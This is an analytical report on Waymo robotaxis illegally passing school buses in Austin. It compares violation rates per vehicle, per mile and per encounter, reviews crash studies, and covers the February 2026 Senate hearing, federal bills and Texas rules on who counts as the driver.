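Waymo published no figures to support its claim in January 2026 to be safer than human drivers around school buses, but its critics offered some. In School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, the technology speaker Jim Harris calculated that each Waymo illegally passed Austin's school buses 65 times as often as the average local vehicle. Koopman had put the difference at roughly ten times. Both estimates divide real counts by the number of vehicles, and dividing by miles instead changes the results a great deal.

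### Shares and rates per vehicle

By mid-January, Austin ISD's police had ticketed Waymo for 24 of more than 7,000 illegal passes, or about 0.3%. Travis Pickford, the assistant police chief, conceded to FOX 7 Austin that this seemed like "a small drop in the bucket". In AJC's *Should Waymo be held to a higher standard than human drivers?*, the traffic reporter Doug Turnbull compared at least six Waymo passes in Atlanta with the roughly 9,000 drivers who pass stopped buses in Georgia every day. He concluded that people have far worse records in school zones.

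Totals like these show that human drivers cause most of the danger at bus stops, but human drivers also far outnumber Waymos, so we can't tell from the totals which is safer.

Harris corrected for this by dividing by vehicles. The district had counted about 8,000 violations between mid-August and 10 February, and 25 by Waymos. Harris put the number of vehicles in greater Austin at 2.1 million and the number of Waymos at just over 100:

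- 8,000 violations among 2.1 million vehicles is one for every 263.
- 25 violations among about 100 Waymos is one for every four.
- 263 divided by four is about 65.

Koopman started from 24 violations and a fleet of 200, which gives 12 per 100 cars. For human drivers, Koopman used an area of about 700,000 residents with about two cars per household and called their violations "more like a 1% problem". Koopman does not show the calculation, but 7,000 violations among roughly 700,000 cars is 1%, which makes Waymo's rate 12 times as high. Two cars per household probably means slightly fewer cars than residents, which would bring the ratio closer to the ten that Koopman mentions elsewhere in the post.

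The two results differ mainly because Harris assumed half as many Waymos and three times as many other vehicles as Koopman did. Koopman's assumptions look more realistic. The count covers only Austin ISD's buses, so a car that stays in the outer suburbs is unlikely to appear in it. Waymo's mileage also suggests a fleet of more than 100.

### Rates per mile

Waymo had driven 3.22 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 10.7 million by the end of December, according to Waymo's safety page. That is 7.5 million miles in six months, or about 41,000 a day. With 100 cars, each would have had to average about 400 miles a day. Across all its cities, Waymo averaged about 130 miles per car per day in that period, assuming its fleet was roughly the 3,067 cars in its December recall. At that average, Waymo would have needed about 300 cars in Austin.

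A taxi that drives all day will also meet more school buses than a private car that is parked most of the time. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives a total of 9.44 billion miles for human drivers in the Austin urban area in 2024, excluding freeways. That is about 12 miles a day for each of Harris's 2.1 million vehicles. Harris's 100 Waymos would each have driven more than 30 times as far, which accounts for most of the factor of 65.

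A rough mileage-adjusted comparison, from the first day of school on 19 August to 12 January, goes as follows:

1. At its average daily mileage, Waymo drove about 6.2 million miles in Austin. Its 24 violations come to 3.9 per million miles.
2. People drove about 3.8 billion miles off the freeways, if the 2024 total still applies and they spread it evenly over the year. Their 7,000 violations come to 1.8 per million miles.
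3. Waymo's rate is therefore about twice the human rate.

The second step counts too many human miles, because the urban area extends well beyond the school district. Koopman's 700,000 cars are a third of Harris's 2.1 million. If a third of the human driving was where the district's buses run, and nearly all of Waymo's was, the human rate would rise to 5.5 per million miles and Waymo's would be about 30% lower.

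| What the count is divided by | Waymo | People | Waymo's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in greater Austin (School Transportation News) | 25 per 100 | 0.38 per 100 | 65 times |
| Vehicles in a smaller area (Koopman) | 12 per 100 | About 1 per 100 | 12 times |
| Miles, whole urban area | 3.9 per million | 1.8 per million | 2.1 times |
| Miles, a third of the urban area | 3.9 per million | 5.5 per million | 0.7 times |
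| Meetings with a stopped bus | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |

The same cameras filmed everyone and the same police reviewed the footage, so uneven detection is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Time of day is a bigger problem, because Waymo's cars also work late evenings and weekends, when few school buses are out, while many people commute during the school run. If Waymo therefore met fewer buses per mile, the mileage figures make it look better than it was. The figures are good enough to reject a factor of 65, but they do not show that Waymo was better than human drivers that autumn.

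Waymo's record in Austin after mid-January is much better. Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles there by the end of June 2026, according to its updated page, which implies about 7.8 million between 15 January and the end of May. The only publicly known violation in that period is the one on 25 March. That is 0.13 violations per million miles, far below either estimate for human drivers, and so large a drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

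But rerouting could explain this just as well as better driving could. NHTSA also seems to know of many incidents outside the Austin count. Most of the incidents it had identified by November 2026 happened after the software update a year earlier, while only seven of Austin's 26 did.

### Meetings with a stopped bus

The most useful figure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus, its signals on, in which a car failed to stop and stay stopped. The closest thing to a total number of such encounters comes from Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, who mentioned "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide in a January statement printed by Education Week (2026). He did not say whether that count includes only stopped buses.

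Suppose it does, and that "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000. Austin had about a tenth of Waymo's miles in late 2025, so its share might be 200 to 900 encounters a week. At the autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week, the cars would have committed a violation in one of every 130 to 600 encounters. If Peña was also counting moving buses, the violation rate was higher.

The human rate is just as uncertain. Austin's 7,000 violations over about 85 school days come to 0.16 a day for each of its 519 buses. If a bus meets 20 vehicles a day that have to stop for it, about one in 125 fails to. If it meets 100, about one in 630 does. Both vehicle counts are guesses, and the resulting rates cover nearly the same range as the guesses for Waymo, so the public numbers can't settle whether Waymo or human drivers do better.

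Determining whether Waymo does better than human drivers around school buses would require knowing how often its cars encountered stopped buses and how often they failed to stop, for each software version, along with the human failure rate on the same streets. Waymo has not published its counts. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters in December 2025, and Bot Mutiny reports that the agency's November 2026 filing marks the incident totals as confidential. Measuring the human failure rate would require counting the vehicles that do stop for a sample of buses, which a school district could do with its own cameras if they keep that footage.

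### Repeat offenders

Pickford's main argument was that Waymo kept getting tickets, whereas about 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second one. Harris wrote that only 1% of human drivers reoffend. Koopman concluded that people are "more trainable than a Waymo robotaxi".

The 98% figure is weaker evidence that drivers learn from tickets than it seems. Koopman estimates that only about 1% of local cars received a ticket that semester. At that rate, an average driver who was ticketed halfway through the semester and learned nothing would have had about a 0.5% chance of getting another ticket before it ended. The actual repeat rate, 2%, is higher, perhaps because ticketed drivers encounter more buses or drive worse than average. Tickets may still deter them, and the district credits a long-term fall in violations to fewer repeat offenders. To show that tickets deter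 drivers, the district would have to compare ticketed drivers with similar drivers who illegally passed a bus but weren't ticketed.

Counting Waymo violations by number plate would produce a similar figure. If 24 violations fell at random on 200 cars, they would involve about 23 cars, and only one or two of those would have a second violation. About 94% of the ticketed Waymos would have no repeat offence, even though their driving had not improved.

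The whole fleet should be treated as one driver when judging whether Waymo learns. All its cars run the same software, so they share its faults, and a ticket can change how they drive only if the company changes that software. Pickford was therefore right to hold all 24 violations against the fleet. Waymo can hardly object, since it also counts the fleet's experience as one driver's, crediting "the Waymo Driver" with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving in a post about its latest data.

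But that single driver covers far more distance than a person does. A lifetime of driving is about 900,000 miles by Waymo's figures (270 million miles over 300 lifetimes). The cars therefore drove nearly seven lifetimes in Austin between August and mid-January and committed 24 violations, or three or four per lifetime. A person would commit between about two and five per lifetime at the two human rates in the table.

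Harris and Koopman count each vehicle as a separate driver when they calculate rates per vehicle, but treat the whole fleet as one driver when they discuss repeat offences. A rate per mile or per encounter with a school bus avoids this inconsistency because it doesn't depend on the number of drivers. Whether the driver corrects its mistakes is a separate question, and Waymo did this badly until mid-January and much better afterwards.

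### The Insurance Institute's study of crashes

Waymo's claim to be safer overall is far better supported than its claim about school buses. The study that supplied the human mileage for Austin comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. It compares Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

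The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, even a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people often fail to report real crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues dealt with this in several steps:

1. They reduced 1,692 federal reports on the most automated cars, from several companies, to 977 separate incidents by removing duplicates.
2. They dropped cases that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or took place while a person was driving. With two incomplete reports also removed, 736 crashes remained.
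3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case.
4. They kept the 159 crashes that were at least possibly reportable. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.
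5. They divided the 64 by Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, and compared the result with police-reported crashes over 222 billion human miles in the same areas and years. They left out freeways, which the driverless Waymos did not yet use.

Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent for Waymo. Waymo's count includes crashes that other drivers caused, and the researchers judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

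Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 4% higher than the human rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, compared with the 1.9 expected of human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

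The method depends on judgement and uses mileage and crash descriptions from Waymo. To avoid favouring Waymo, the researchers counted every "maybe" as a crash that someone would have reported. They also did not adjust for crashes that people hide from the police, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.

Empty cars create a bias in the other direction, because nobody inside can get hurt. Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of those, 81% caused no injury, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone on board. The researchers give this as one reason for the low injury rate.

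The study is much less informative about children near schools. It includes one driverless Waymo crash involving a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The study also ends in December 2024, eight months before the Austin violations began.

### Waymo's own figures

More recent figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In Austin, where Waymo has now driven 21 million miles, it reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. These figures are much better evidence about Austin than the two crashes in the IIHS study.

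Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the 93 expected of human drivers. Waymo's frequent claim of "12x fewer" such crashes came from an earlier version of this comparison. The count was five at the end of 2025, so the Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the two that Waymo has added since. The page does not separate children from adults.

Waymo's human benchmark covers the counties where its cars drive and gives more weight to the areas where they drive most. The company also raises the human injury-crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

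Several other limits affect what the figures mean:

- **The standard of comparison.** The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Beating it shows that replacing the average driver helps, but a careful driver would also beat it.
- **Driving conditions.** The comparison covers surface streets only and does not adjust for time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
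- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which do not depend on anyone being inside, also fell by 82%.
- **Deaths.** Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison of fatal crashes alone.
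- **Incidents without a crash.** The Verge Today notes that the federal data behind these figures rarely include cases such as a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. They leave out illegal school-bus passes for the same reason.

### A good average and a recurring failure

The last of these limits explains how Waymo can have an excellent crash record and still fail repeatedly around school buses. None of the 26 known violations in Austin involved a collision, so they don't count toward its crash rate.

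Most of Waymo's advantage over human drivers comes from situations that don't involve school buses. At junctions, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. That difference makes up nearly half of the total reduction. A car can be very good at junctions and still mishandle a school bus's stop arm, because the two tasks require it to recognise different things and follow different rules.

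Human weaknesses vary from one driver to the next, but a weakness in Waymo's software can affect the whole fleet on the same day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026 over two other failures. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. These failures occurred despite the fleet's low average and do not cancel it out.

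Koopman argues that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in every situation. Applied strictly, this standard could keep a car that prevents hundreds of injuries off the road because it is slightly worse than people at something rare. The standard is easier to defend for school buses, where the law is clear, a careful driver can easily comply, and Waymo could have restricted its cars near buses without stopping its entire service. Waymo's average safety record would justify accepting its failure around school buses only if fixing or avoiding that failure meant giving up much of the safety benefit elsewhere.

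### Miles on earlier software

Koopman's doubt about mileage from earlier software also applies to these averages, because a new version can lose an ability that an old one had. The recall supports this, because the 96 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of June 2025 could not have revealed a fault that the August release introduced.

Waymo defends combining data from different versions of its system by saying that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part for a reliable comparison. It adds that researchers often combine several manufacturers' systems when studying technologies such as automatic braking, and that recent miles make up a growing share of its total. These are good reasons to combine versions when measuring the average effect of Waymo's cars so far. Before each release, Waymo relies on separate tests and a formal safety case, a documented argument that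 the system is safe enough to deploy. Waymo used this process in August 2025 to approve the software it later recalled.

Comparing the two editions of Waymo's page gives a rough test of whether the cars' past crash rate predicts their later one. The cars had about 120 injury crashes in the 171 million miles up to the end of 2025. The later edition adds 100 million miles, mostly from the first half of 2026, with about 60 injury crashes. The rate fell slightly, from about 0.7 per million miles to 0.6, even though the software had changed. Past mileage seems to be a reasonable guide to how often the next version will crash, but only testing that version with stopped buses can show whether it will wait for children to cross.

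## From February 2026: new cities, a Senate hearing and public reaction

Ten days after one of its cars hit the girl in Santa Monica, Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion to expand. Its announcement, *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), values the company at $126 billion, including the new money, and names Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia as lead investors alongside Alphabet, Waymo's parent company. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's contribution at $13 billion. If that is right, other investors supplied only about $3 billion, so the round mostly reflects Alphabet's confidence in Waymo.

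### Growth during the investigations

Waymo kept adding cities and cars while the federal cases were open:

- 23 to 29 January: the NTSB opened its Austin case, the collision took place in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened and disclosed its investigation of it.
- 2 February: Waymo announced the funding.
- 4 February: Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified to a Senate committee.
- 24 February: Waymo started service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. This took it from six metropolitan markets to ten, according to Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026).
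- 3 March: the NTSB released its first accounts of the Austin and Santa Monica incidents.
- 25 March: a Waymo car passed another stopped bus in Austin.
- 20 October: news outlets reported that Waymo planned to quintuple its fleet to 20,000, a headline carried in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).
- 4 November: Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities and provided more than 500,000 trips a week, according to the investment research firm Sacra.
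- 9 November: NHTSA announced its recall query into the school-bus fix.

Waymo's recalls give more exact counts of its driverless fleet, which grew by almost half, from 3,067 cars in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026. About 300 cars in the commercial fleet were Ojais, Waymo's next-generation vehicle, when the company opened the model to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). The school-bus recall concerned the fifth-generation system, so Waymo would have to test again how the newer vehicles handle school buses.

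Ridership grew more slowly than Waymo had hoped. In February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for more than one million rides a week by the end of the year, EVMagz reported. In early November, it was providing about half that many.

There is no public evidence that Waymo delayed a launch, or set special rules for school hours in a new city, because of Austin or Santa Monica. The Associated Press reported that Waymo at first limited the February launches to a small number of its app's users, but the company did not connect the limit with schools. The obstacle in Chicago was also unrelated. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that Waymo was mapping streets there in November while a state bill for a pilot programme stalled and ride-hailing drivers warned of job losses.

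Three of the four February launches were in Texas, where the cars had to follow the same school-bus stopping rule they had broken in Austin. Similar violations could go unnoticed in a school district without cameras on its buses.

With a planned fleet of 20,000 cars, even a low failure rate would be noticeable. If each car drove 130 miles a day, roughly the average in late 2025, the fleet would cover 2.6 million miles daily. That would mean about ten illegal passes a day at the rate Austin recorded in autumn 2025, or one every three days at the much lower rate of spring 2026. Austin may not be typical of other cities, and the actual number would depend heavily on whether the improvement there was real and whether it holds elsewhere.

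### What senators asked about the buses and the child

The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing, "Hit the Road, Mac: The Future of Self-Driving Cars", on 4 February. Peña appeared with Lars Moravy of Tesla, Jeff Farrah of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina.

*Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) does not mention school buses or Santa Monica. In it, Peña repeated the company's crash statistics and described the checks that precede each software release. The last check is approval by a Safety Board made up of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives. Peña therefore has one of the three final votes in the process that approved the recalled software.

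Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's chairman and a supporter of wider use of driverless cars, raised both incidents. According to a transcript, *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), he asked what safeguards Waymo had added since the Austin incidents and how it verified that they would protect children. Peña replied that Waymo was evaluating every event and had already made many software changes "to dramatically improve our performance". He mentioned the work with Austin ISD on lighting patterns and the thousands of school-bus encounters the cars handled each week.

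Peña did not answer the part about verification. He gave no failure rate before or after the changes, no test that the new software had passed and no date for solving the problem. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) noted that he also did not commit to keeping the cars away from school buses while the data collection and testing continued. His claim of improvement may still have been right, since the district later reported no violations between 14 January and 25 March.

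Cruz asked what lessons Waymo had drawn from the Santa Monica collision and how a human driver might have fared. Peña said he was grateful that the girl had been able to walk away. He said the car had detected her as she emerged from behind "a parked SUV" and had responded faster than Waymo's model of an attentive human would have. "We mitigated harm", he concluded. The NTSB later reported that the SUV was waiting in a queue, not parked. Peña did not name a lesson or discuss how fast a car should pass a line of vehicles outside a school, the main issue in NHTSA's investigation.

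To judge such answers, Smith suggested asking after a crash whether the system did at least as well as a human driver, at least as well as competing technology, and better than the last system that failed. Peña addressed the first question for the Santa Monica collision. The third matters most for the school-bus violations, because Waymo's cars kept committing them after the company had announced a fix.

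Smith also told the committee that the best guide to a driverless car's safety is whether its maker can be trusted to explain what went wrong and what it has learned. Waymo did part of this by publishing the speeds in the Santa Monica collision and filing a recall that described the software fault, but it had not explained the violations that followed.

Senators also asked who would pay when a car causes harm. Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked whether Waymo would accept liability for a software error, and Peña said it would. But he declined to take a position on the binding arbitration clause in Waymo's passenger terms, saying it was outside his expertise. The clause would matter little to a child struck on the street, who has not agreed to Waymo's terms.

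Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was more concerned about the regulator. She said that NHTSA had lost 25% of its staff, that its automation office had at one point been down to four people, and that the agency had opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. If the agency is that short of specialists, it will depend more on Waymo's analysis to decide whether the school-bus fix worked.

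### Remote workers abroad

The exchange about remote assistance attracted the most attention. Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had written to seven companies the day before, asked whether people help the cars through difficult situations. Peña said people do help, but "do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to The Blaze. He called their advice "just one additional input". He confirmed that some of these workers are in the Philippines. When Markey asked how many, Peña answered, "I just don't have that number."

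Two weeks later, Waymo said it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*). With a fleet of about 3,000 cars, that is roughly one agent for every 40, which supports Peña's statement that agents are not driving the cars in the ordinary sense.

Koopman thinks the distinction lets the industry avoid accountability, and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers in practice. "Driver" is a poor description of the agent in the 12 January incident, who only answered a question. But the car stayed stopped until it received the answer and then passed the bus, so "just one additional input" understates the agent's role.

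None of the senators could have asked Peña about the agent's mistake, because the NTSB did not disclose it until a month after the hearing. Peña did not mention it when Cruz asked about the buses. He may not have been free to, since the NTSB restricts what the parties to an investigation can reveal.

Markey followed up on 31 March with a report and a letter urging NHTSA to investigate. Senator Markey's office (2026) said that only Waymo among the seven companies used remote workers overseas, and that only Waymo had a substantial share of remote workers without an American driving licence. Markey promised a bill setting standards for the workers' location and qualifications, connection delays, and reporting.

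Reporting rules could require Waymo to disclose the remote assistance figures it withheld from Markey. The other standards would have done little to prevent the known failure in Austin, because the remote assistance agent was in Michigan.

### Federal bills

The main House bill on driverless cars predates the Santa Monica collision. Robert Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in early January. It would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

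A revised text dated 8 February, Bilirakis (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*, mentions school buses by name. It would require every manufacturer to have a safety case and to explain in it how its system meets a list of competencies. Two of them cover the Austin violations:

- The system can detect and respond to objects and events it is likely to meet, "including emergency vehicles, emergency personnel, and school buses".
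- The system can comply with state and local traffic law.

The second is stricter for a stopped bus, because a car that stops and then drives on has responded to the bus but has still broken Texas law. The list does not mention school zones, although the duty to obey local law would include their speed limits. Another competency, responding appropriately to pedestrians, is closer to NHTSA's question about the Santa Monica collision.

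The bill would change less for Waymo than this list suggests. The company already prepares safety cases, and Peña's testimony listed a federal requirement for them first among its legislative priorities. Under the bill, the manufacturer would itself conclude that its system is safe and would give NHTSA the safety case on request. The parts most relevant to Austin would be optional, including how a company checks software updates for new risks and investigates incidents and near misses.

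The bill's national database would not close the reporting gap either. Companies would have to report crashes and the total miles their cars drive each quarter. That would include the Santa Monica collision, in which the car struck a pedestrian, but not the 26 known violations in Austin, because nobody was hit.

On 10 February a House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Dingell, who had withdrawn as a sponsor, voted against it but still expected a bipartisan law eventually, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. Members disagreed about how far the bill should override state and local rules and whether it would require enough data.

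The disagreement kept major provisions on driverless cars out of a broader package, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 48 to 1 for the act on 21 May (*E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). The committee's leaders still hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the five-year transport bill (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

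That transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, cleared a different House committee by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. It would require a human operator on board any self-driving bus or other commercial vehicle that mainly carries children, but this rule would not affect a robotaxi that meets an ordinary school bus. The bill would also order a study of whether NHTSA's current incident reporting is adequate, which could lead to reports of dangerous driving that does not end in a crash.

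Two other proposals have little to do with schools. In July, Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from the San Francisco area, introduced a bill to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026). *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage had drawn scrutiny to the cars in San Francisco.

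Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act would define where and when automated systems can operate safely, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. Markey raised it at the hearing while questioning Tesla, but its approach is close to Koopman's proposal that Waymo remove stopped school buses from its operational design domain.

### Parents, unions and supporters

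Austin parents interviewed in January were more worried about how Waymo's cars behave near children than about the company's overall record. Amber White told FOX 7 Austin there was "definitely outrage from the community". Rogelio Perez said that human drivers in a school zone look around because they know children may be there, and that the cars "don't react as we do". Natalie Hernandez was thankful nobody had been hurt but wondered what would happen if one day someone was.

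Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, a road-safety group, supported Waymo. Its spokesperson Leonora Camner, a parent, said she was relieved that the girl had not been seriously hurt, but called speeding and distracted human drivers the most persistent danger to children. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes her as saying that more Waymos, along with better street design and traffic calming, would move the city towards safer streets.

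Perez and Camner disagree partly because they have different drivers in mind. Perez described an attentive driver who looks out for children before any appear. Camner was thinking of the drivers who actually pass the school, some of whom speed or look at their phones. The crash statistics support Camner on the average driver, but they provide little evidence on whether Waymo's cars match the driver Perez described.

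Teamsters California demanded that the state's Public Utilities Commission suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely. Its co-chairs, Peter Finn and Victor Mineros, called NHTSA's investigation a "horrifying wake-up call" and said that robotaxis "threaten workers' jobs and are now terrorizing our kids". The union has an interest in limiting driverless cars to protect jobs, and fixing the school-bus problem would not address that concern. Its safety complaint still has a factual basis, because the violations continued after the recall.

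Some of Waymo's supporters also had economic reasons. When Waymo (2026) announced its February launches, Katie Ferrier of the Greater San Antonio Chamber of Commerce said that the company's investment signalled confidence in the city's workforce and infrastructure. Cruz told the hearing that driverless cars would create jobs and that they never drive drunk or text at the wheel. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, a Democrat, argued that lawmakers should judge driverless cars' accidents against the roughly 100 people who die on American roads each day.

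Distrust of self-driving vehicles was already widespread before the Santa Monica collision. At the time of the hearing, WCBM's *Self-driving car industry ‘trying to overcome human error’* cited a 2025 survey by the motoring association AAA in which 13% of drivers trusted self-driving vehicles, 61% were afraid of them and 26% were unsure. The survey asked about the technology in general, not Waymo. Opinion polls do not show how the wider public reacted to the events in Austin and Santa Monica, and only a later survey using the same questions could show whether those events increased distrust.

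Ridership figures cannot replace a poll either, because Waymo added cars and cities as weekly trips rose from more than 400,000 in February to more than 500,000 in November. The figures also cover only people who chose to use the service, and the parent of a child waiting for a school bus may never have done so.

### Whether Waymo should have paused

In January, Austin ISD was still asking Waymo to stop operating while students were using school buses, a request it first made in November. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, told The Verge that this was "not a heavy lift", because it meant stopping for about 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. That may be how long the rush lasts at one school, but the hours in the district's November letter added up to more than eight a day, because its buses serve many schools with different timetables.

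The best argument against so long a pause is that human drivers would have replaced many of the cancelled rides. A rough estimate for Austin uses Waymo's own crash figures and its average of 41,000 miles a day in late 2025:

1. If the cars spread their driving evenly over the day, a pause in the district's hours would remove about 14,000 miles each school day.
2. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and estimates 3.25 for human drivers.
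3. If people drove all the missing miles, there would be about one additional injury crash every five weeks of school.

The real number would probably be lower. Some passengers would walk, take a bus or travel later, and a passenger's own car would not cover the miles that a Waymo drives empty between rides.

It is not clear that a pause would have reduced illegal passes of school buses in Austin, because human drivers would also have committed some. Between the end of the software rollout on 17 November and 14 January, Waymo drove about 2.4 million miles in the city and committed six known violations. At the two human rates estimated earlier, people driving the same distance would have committed between four and 13, or between two and seven if they drove only half as far.

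These figures make an eight-hour citywide shutdown hard to justify by the number of injuries alone. But they don't account for how severe the injuries would be, and nobody knows whether a Waymo that passes a bus is more or less likely to hit a child than a human driver who does the same. Waymo's cars may be better at detecting a child who steps out, and some human drivers who pass a bus never noticed it.

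Koopman objected to this kind of trade-off in principle, writing that Waymo had chosen "to gamble with children's lives" and that "it is not their gamble to make". The objection is strong because the children at a bus stop did not choose to take part. But refusing every such trade-off would lead to additional crashes, and the people hurt in them would include pedestrians, some of them children, who also had no say.

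A narrower restriction would have avoided most of this conflict. Waymo could have routed its cars around known bus stops at the scheduled times, as Koopman had suggested, and still completed nearly all its rides. Cummings's 90-minute restriction, applied only to streets near schools, would also have disrupted service far less than the district's proposal. Waymo could reasonably cite its crash record against a demand that it stop driving for a third of the day, but that record does not explain why the company announced no restriction near stopped buses after its first fix failed.

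Cummings also thought that Waymo could have avoided a large public investigation by voluntarily staying out of school zones. That is doubtful for the NHTSA investigation, which the agency opened over the Atlanta video a month before Austin ISD asked for a pause. It is more plausible for the NTSB investigation, because that agency acted only after several more violations.

The Santa Monica collision is a weaker reason for a pause. The car had just taken a passenger to the school, and without Waymo, a person with slower reactions would probably have driven that passenger. Moving the drop-off point or slowing further beside the queue would have addressed the danger more directly.

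By late February, a pause in Austin appeared less necessary, but Waymo had not explained the improvement, so parents could not judge whether it would last. Another violation followed in March.

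## What Texas, Georgia, California and their cities could do, and what they did

When Waymo refused to stop driving during school hours, Austin ISD could penalize it only with a $300 ticket. Only the state of Texas could restrict the cars, and it had no enforceable permit scheme for them until May 2026. Georgia and California had different gaps in their powers.

### Austin's $300 tickets

The district's police review the bus cameras' footage and approve or reject each violation. If they approve one, the vehicle's registered owner has to pay, whoever was driving. This required a city ordinance, which the district obtained in 2016, according to FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*. The district keeps 65% of the revenue and the camera contractor takes the rest.

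Austin ISD explains in its guide to the programme that the fine is a civil penalty. An owner who ignores it may face extra charges and a collection agency, but not an arrest warrant, and the fine does not go on the owner's driving record.

This makes it easy to ticket a driverless car, because nobody has to identify a driver. It also makes the ticket a weak deterrent, because the state's larger fines and licence suspensions require a conviction, and a camera ticket does not lead to one. Tickets for all 26 known violations, at $300 each, would have cost Waymo $7,800, a trivial sum for a company of its size.

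Bad publicity probably mattered more. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that Waymo did not want to be known for risking schoolchildren's lives, which would be "a terrible black eye".

### Who counts as the driver in Texas

Texas police can cite Waymo when one of its cars illegally passes a school bus, and they could do so before the state revised its law in 2025. The earlier law, from 2017, treated the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator for the purposes of traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the 2025 revision, makes the system itself the operator whenever it is engaged, but any citation goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorisation, to the company that holds the authorisation.

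The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) defines the operator slightly differently in its *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026), as the person or entity that causes the system to engage. This conflicts with the statute, but an officer following either definition would still hold Waymo responsible.

The 2017 law also treated the system as licensed to drive. The new law removes that provision and requires no licence while the system is driving, so a court has no driver's licence to suspend if a Waymo repeatedly passes school buses.

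Austin could not write its own rules for driverless cars, because Texas has barred cities from regulating them since 2017. The new law repeats that no city or other local body may impose a "regulation related to the operation of an automated motor vehicle". An order keeping driverless cars off the road during school hours, or away from bus stops, would almost certainly fall under that ban. The camera ordinance presumably does not, because it applies to the owner of any vehicle.

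City staff instead collect reports of dangerous incidents and pass them to the companies, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. By March 2026 the city had logged 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses and blocked traffic, the Texas Tribune reported.

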